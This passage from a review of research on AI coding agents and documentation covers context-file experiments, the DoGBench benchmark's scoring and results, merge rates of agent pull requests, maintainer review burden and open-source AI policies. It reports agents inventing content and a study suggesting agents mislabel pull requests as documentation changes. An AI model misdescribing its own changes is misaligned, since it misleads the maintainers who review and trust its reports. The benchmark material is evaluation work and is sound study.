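A smaller experiment also found no benefit from longer generated documentation. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three attempts per task. The agents worked under three conditions: with no context file, with the project's own context file, or with a wiki they could consult when needed. For two of the projects, the wiki was automatically generated and about 10 and 18 times as long as the context file. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 attempts without context, 25 with the context file and 25 with the wiki. Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 without context, 29 with the context file and 27 with the wiki.

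The experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect, but the failures suggest why more text didn't help. Khatri looked at attempts that failed only a few tests and found mistakes in design or implementation, such as a correct rule connected to the wrong check. None of these mistakes came from a missing fact that a context file could have supplied.

These experiments make it less likely that SWE-Agent's five extra fixes reflect a general benefit. The conditions differed, because SWE-Agent received passages chosen for each issue. But Khatri's agents could also look up relevant pages, and that did not help them.

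A context file can still save time if it contains a fact that takes a long time to discover. The file for opshin, one of Khatri's three projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the context file, and 1.67 times with a wiki page containing the same text. It finished about 24% sooner with either the file or the wiki page. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in one agent on one project, so it needs confirmation.

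Warnings like this could help explain why findings on cost differ. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that context files reduced both the average completion time and the average amount of text agents generated by about 20%, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files increased cost. The reduction in text came mainly from a few very expensive runs. A file that prevents a few such runs can save more than it costs to include, while one that repeats the README makes every task more expensive.

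Few maintainers could run an experiment large enough to show whether a generated context file helps on their own project. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. It is more practical to go through the file line by line and delete everything an agent could easily learn from the code or existing documentation.

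## Updating existing documentation and getting the change accepted

Documentation work in a mature project usually means updating existing pages. When someone changes the code, a person or an agent has to decide whether the change makes the documentation wrong or incomplete, find every affected page, and write an edit that the maintainers will accept. Often no edit is needed because users will never notice the code change.

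Earlier benchmarks don't require a model to decide whether documentation needs updating. CoDocBench (2025), for example, only covers docstring updates after code changes. Liu and colleagues built DoGBench (2026) to test both that decision and the update itself, on documentation for a product's users.

DoGBench has 292 items from open-source projects, including Helm, the analytics tool PostHog and the marketing tool Mautic. In each item, an agent receives a repository as it stood before a change, plus a trigger. In 139 items the trigger is a code change that requires a documentation update, and in 66 it is a reported gap in the documentation. In the other 87, the agent should abstain.

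Most of the benchmark's items come from past pull requests. When a pull request had changed both code and documentation, Liu and colleagues gave the agent only the code. When it had changed only documentation, they wrote a request based on the linked issues and discussions. They kept only documentation updates of 5 to 500 changed lines, which excludes typo fixes and complete rewrites.

### From a rubric to a score

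Each item that needs an update has its own rubric, with an average of 16 criteria. CodeWiki's rubrics listed topics to cover, whereas these also specify facts that the patch (the proposed edit) must get right, pages it must update and content it must not include. About four criteria per item are critical, meaning that failing any one would be enough to send the patch back for revision. Critical defects include invented commands and omissions that stop readers from completing their main task.

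The score for a patch starts as:

100 × (requirements met − prohibited items included) / requirements that apply

The score can't fall below 0, and a patch with a critical defect can't score above 60. If 15 requirements apply and a patch meets 13 but includes an invented command, the formula gives 100 × (13 − 1) / 15 = 80, and the cap lowers this to 60. Without the cap, getting many small things right could offset a dangerous instruction. Liu and colleagues chose 60 as a matter of policy and did not derive it from what maintainers accept.

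One of the better patches, by GLM 5.2, scored 92.3. The task was to explain how to measure test coverage in Pants, a build tool, when a project splits its tests across several machines. The patch explained that each machine's report covers only its own tests, gave the commands for combining the reports, and added a link from the guide on splitting tests. It left out a warning about a setting that can make untouched files show 0% coverage.

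GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.4 for documenting a change to Jujutsu, a version control tool. The change added a data type for text that may not be valid UTF-8, the standard encoding. The agent described the new type but did not mention that converting it to an ordinary string fails if the text is invalid. It also updated the documented return types of two functions but missed a third, although that change was in the code it received. Both omissions were critical, but the score was already below the cap of 60.

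An agent's delivered quality is its average score on the items that need an update, with 0 for each one it leaves alone. Abstention recall is the percentage of the other items on which it correctly makes no edit. The composite score is the harmonic mean of the two. For Qwen3.8 Max, the top scorer, this is:

2 × 34.1 × 77.1 / (34.1 + 77.1) = 47.3

An ordinary average would be 55.6, but an agent that never edited anything would score 50 by that measure and 0 by the harmonic mean.

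### Results for seven agents

The main results come from 117 items, 82 of which need an update. Liu and colleagues keep the rubrics for these items private. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, and the others in OpenCode, an open-source agent program. The last column gives the percentage of needed updates that each agent delivered without a critical defect.

| Model | Composite score | Delivered quality | Abstention recall | Free of critical defects |
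|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 77.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 48.6 | 39.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 82.9 | 23.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43.9 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 85.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 57.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 36.6 |

The order at the top means little, because one more correct abstention out of 35 would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to about 47.5 and put it first. How the agents fail is more informative. The two GPT models produced the best patches but often edited documentation that needed no change. Claude Opus 4.8 made the fewest unnecessary edits but missed 17 of the 82 needed updates.

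The best result in the last column, GPT-5.6 Sol's 39.0%, is only 32 of 82 updates. For the other 50, a maintainer who relied on the model would have to find and fix a serious problem or write the update from scratch.

### Deciding whether to edit

Agents often made unnecessary edits because an internal name sounded like a user-facing feature, or because an existing page mentioned the component that had changed. Once an agent decided to edit, it tended to look for a place for the text and did not reconsider, even when it later found evidence that no update was needed.

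The opposite mistake often began when an agent searched the documentation for the feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had left it undocumented on purpose. But an unintended gap gives the same search result, and in some items the agent was supposed to fill that gap.

Unnecessary edits matter more in practice than the composite score suggests. Liu and colleagues estimate that about six routine pull requests need no documentation update for every one that does, whereas most items in DoGBench need one. At that ratio, 100 of every 700 routine pull requests would need an update. If GPT-5.6 Sol performed as it did on the benchmark, it would attempt 95 of those updates and complete 39 without a critical defect, but it would also make about 309 unnecessary edits. Claude Opus 4.8 would attempt 79, complete 24 without a critical defect, and make about 86 unnecessary edits. The real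 numbers of unnecessary edits would probably be lower, because the benchmark leaves out easy cases such as version bumps. Still, someone has to read each unnecessary edit, and any that are merged make the useful text harder to find.

One agent could decide when to edit and another could write the patch. If GLM 5.2 made the decisions and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote with its usual quality, the composite score would be about 53. This is only an estimate calculated from the published results, since Liu and colleagues did not test such a pair, but the potential gain is larger than the difference between most of the agents.

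### What was wrong with the patches

Liu and colleagues examined 1,267 patches from earlier runs of the benchmark to find out why patches fell short, so the rates below don't describe the scored runs exactly. A patch can have several problems, and the table leaves out a few categories.

| Problem | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Task-completion gap: a missing step, decision or check that the reader needs | 45.5% |
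| Technical inaccuracy | 36.6% |
| Missing explanation of the core concept or capability | 32.5% |
| Missing prerequisites, such as permissions or versions | 21.0% |
| Text in a place where readers are unlikely to find it | 20.7% |
| No indication of who needs the feature or when to use it | 19.9% |
| Another page on the same subject left outdated | 13.3% |
| Fabricated content | 6.1% |
| Example that would not work | 2.5% |

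Technical inaccuracies were six times as common as fabricated content. Many presented something true only under certain conditions as true in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in a patch about Helm 4 and Server-Side Apply, a method in which the cluster, not Helm, works out how to combine changes to its configuration. The patch began by describing this method as the default for both installing and upgrading software, but it is the default only for new installations. Software installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method after an upgrade unless the user switches.

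The agent explained the exception further down, but a reader who stopped after the opening sentence would get the default wrong. A statement-level checker could catch the error only if it had the code that handles upgrades from Helm 3.

Task-completion gaps are harder to detect automatically, because every sentence can be true. GPT-5.5 correctly documented how to select an older version of Apollo Federation, a system for combining web APIs, in the Python library Strawberry GraphQL. The documentation omitted the reason to do this, which is to upgrade Strawberry while an older Apollo server is still in use. A reader who needs the setting might not realize that it solves their problem.

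The records of the agents' work suggest how these problems arose. In 36.0% of the runs, the agent described an interface without examining how people use it. In 33.1%, it made a plausible assumption instead of reading the code or test that would have settled a question. In 30.1%, it found one suitable page and stopped looking for others. In 6.4%, it found the correct fact but then omitted or contradicted it while writing.

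More computing time may not solve this by itself. Agents put hardly any more effort into difficult items than into easy ones, with rank correlations of about 0.03, and longer runs were not clearly linked to any particular cause. Liu and colleagues informally tried scratch notes, explicit verification and instructions to consider the reader's goal, but without a controlled comparison, so it is unclear whether any of these help. A maintainer can still ask an agent to list every affected page, and the code that supports each planned statement, before it starts writing. The list is much shorter than a finished patch and makes a missing page easy to notice.

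### How far to trust the scores

People make critical mistakes too. Liu and colleagues show four human-written patches that projects accepted despite such mistakes, with scores from 31.2 to 55.6. One, for the cost-monitoring tool OpenCost, tells readers to store a password in one section of a cluster and then run the program in another section, where it can't read the password. Liu and colleagues don't give an average score for the human patches, so we can't tell how far the agents are behind people, and a score of 47.3 doesn't mean that an agent is 47.3% as good as an expert.

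Models wrote the rubrics and did the scoring, and people checked part of this work. Maintainers reviewed 42 items and, for 41 of them, agreed with the benchmark's decision on whether to edit. The generated rubrics covered 90.9% of the criteria that maintainers had approved for the same items, but only 59.8% of the generated criteria had a counterpart in the maintainers' rubrics. Many of the extra criteria were routine checks that reviewers leave unstated. Others may describe improvements that a maintainer would not insist on, in which case the agents' scores are too low.

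The scoring model, GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed with a human reference on 93.9% of 330 criteria. That is good for a model judge, but with 16 criteria per patch it means about one wrong verdict per patch. If the errors are spread evenly, about a fifth of patches have a wrong verdict on at least one critical criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the research for the rubrics, although a model from another family audited them. The two GPT agents produced the best patches, and the published checks can't rule out that GPT models' role in the evaluation gave them some advantage.

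Each agent attempted each item only once, so the results don't show how often it would repeat a success. Some abstention items are based only on the fact that nobody updated the documentation within 90 days. If the maintainers forgot, an agent that correctly made the edit lost credit for it.

The lack of web access probably mattered less. Liu and colleagues reviewed 683 runs on items that no agent had solved and found only 10 in which the agent tried to look up outside information it needed. Memorization doesn't seem to have helped much, since the agents did no better overall on popular projects than on little-known ones.

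Promptless, the documentation company that employs two of the paper's authors, benefits if general coding agents look inadequate. The paper doesn't include a score for the company's own product, but it makes 175 items and their rubrics public, so others can check the method. None of the seven agents uses Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2, which are newer and may well do better but don't appear to have published DoGBench scores yet.

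### How often projects merge agents' documentation

Real projects merge most of the documentation changes that agents submit. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, analyzed pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, up to August 2025:

| Agent | Documentation pull requests | Merged | New features merged, for comparison |
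|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,570 | 92% | 81% |
| Claude Code | 32 | 75% | 57% |
| Cursor | 207 | 74% | 60% |
| Devin | 620 | 71% | 54% |
| GitHub Copilot | 458 | 61% | 38% |

About 84% of all these documentation pull requests were successful, or 68% excluding those from Codex. Both figures are far above the 39.0% of updates that the best agent in DoGBench delivered without a critical defect, even though the agents in DoGBench are newer. One likely reason is that many real documentation changes are small corrections, which DoGBench leaves out.

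Merging often involves little visible review, so a high merge rate is weak evidence that the documentation was correct. Of all the agents' pull requests, including those for code, 90.6% received no review comments, and for Codex the figure was 98.2%. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026), which uses the same collection of pull requests, called AIDev, reports that merged changes with both code and documentation took a median of 40 seconds from submission to merging. That is too short to check documentation against code, although someone may have read the text before the agent submitted it.

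*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026), which also uses AIDev, reports that developers accepted 86.8% of the lines that agents had written. This is the average share of lines that survived in 102 of the 119 files that a person changed after an agent, not a merge rate. The average excludes the other 17 files, in which the person deleted more lines than the agent had added.

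Yamasaki and colleagues also found that 29.0% of the agents' documentation pull requests changed no documentation file, compared with 16.6% of those by people. They suggest that agents mislabel their changes. But docstrings and comments are in source files, which the study counted as code, so some of these pull requests may have changed documentation.

### Missed updates

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that 63.2% of 29,669 agent pull requests changed code without changing any documentation file. This doesn't show whether agents update documentation too rarely, because most changes don't need an update. Liu and colleagues estimate that routine pull requests that should leave the documentation alone outnumber those that should change it by six to one, which puts them at about 86% of the total. The two figures come from different projects, and De Michele and Tantithamthavorn did not count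 docstrings or external websites as documentation. They also had no comparable figures for people.

The study also found that when an agent changed a code file without updating documentation, a later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the original change had included documentation. Some files never need documentation, which could explain much of the difference. But a gap of about 19 percentage points remained in comparisons of files within the same project, with a wide margin of error (3 to 35 points). Projects that skip an update therefore can't rely on an agent to notice the gap later.

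### The cost of review

Maintainers have to read a generated edit even if they reject it. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labeled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-quality generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. These figures cover all kinds of contributions, not only documentation.

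Two Python projects, Transformers and the command-line library click, received 42% of the flagged pull requests, while half of the affected repositories had fewer than five. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786, but they had already judged these contributions to be poor, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often they accept AI-assisted work in general. The true number of such contributions is probably higher, since many projects don't label them.

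Broader evidence is consistent with this. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), the number of pull requests to 294 widely used projects rose after 2025, while the share that maintainers merged fell. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, those running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were "low quality or AI-generated" (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). That figure combines low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, so it also includes good AI-assisted changes.

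Maintainers may not welcome an edit even when it is correct. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers, one of whom had redone small fixes by hand instead of merging a bot's version, to avoid giving an agent credit.

### Project rules on generated documentation

Most projects with a written policy on AI allow it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, a category that includes documentation, and 14.9% forbid it. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 67.3% expect them to be closely involved, for example by testing the change and answering questions about it. The search of those 2,000 repositories found only 245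 policies, so most of the repositories have none.

Some projects have stricter rules for documentation than for code. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the programming language's main repository, allows model-written code under certain conditions but bans documentation originally written by a model, even if someone edits it afterwards. The ban includes comments on functions. It exempts trivial changes, such as typo fixes and links, if the contributor discloses the use of a model. The policy doesn't cover separate repositories or the documentation of the language itself.

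EFF, a digital rights organization, accepts model-written code if the contributor understands it, but requires people to write the comments and documentation. NLnet Labs, which develops internet infrastructure software, bans both code and documentation written by models, and elementary's *Generative AI Policy* bans all generated contributions.

Other projects leave the decision to the contributor. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, accepts AI-assisted documentation if the contributor discloses it in the pull request and in each commit. The *AI/LLM tool policy* of PROJ, a mapping library, allows contributors to submit generated documentation after checking and editing it themselves.

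The main argument for strict rules is that reviewers have limited time. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests when it adopted its policy. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that a polished contribution used to be a sign that its author had put in effort and understood the change, but no longer is. This applies especially to documentation, because the automated tests that can reject broken code usually can't catch a false sentence, so a reviewer has to read the text carefully.

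There is also a good case against judging a change by how it was written. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) describes submitting a tested bug fix to the Godot game engine and having it rejected because he had disclosed his use of AI. He argues that such rules punish honesty and keep useful fixes out of projects, and that contributors should instead have to understand and take responsibility for their work. His example is a code fix, which a reviewer can test. Documentation reviewers need another way to confirm that the contributor has checked the work.

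A project that accepts generated documentation could ask contributors to list the code, test or discussion that supports each new statement about behavior. The contributor would then do much of the checking, and the reviewer would have specific evidence to verify. For the Helm 4 patch, the contributor would have had to find support for the default in both installations and upgrades, and the exception for Helm 3 would have been hard to miss.
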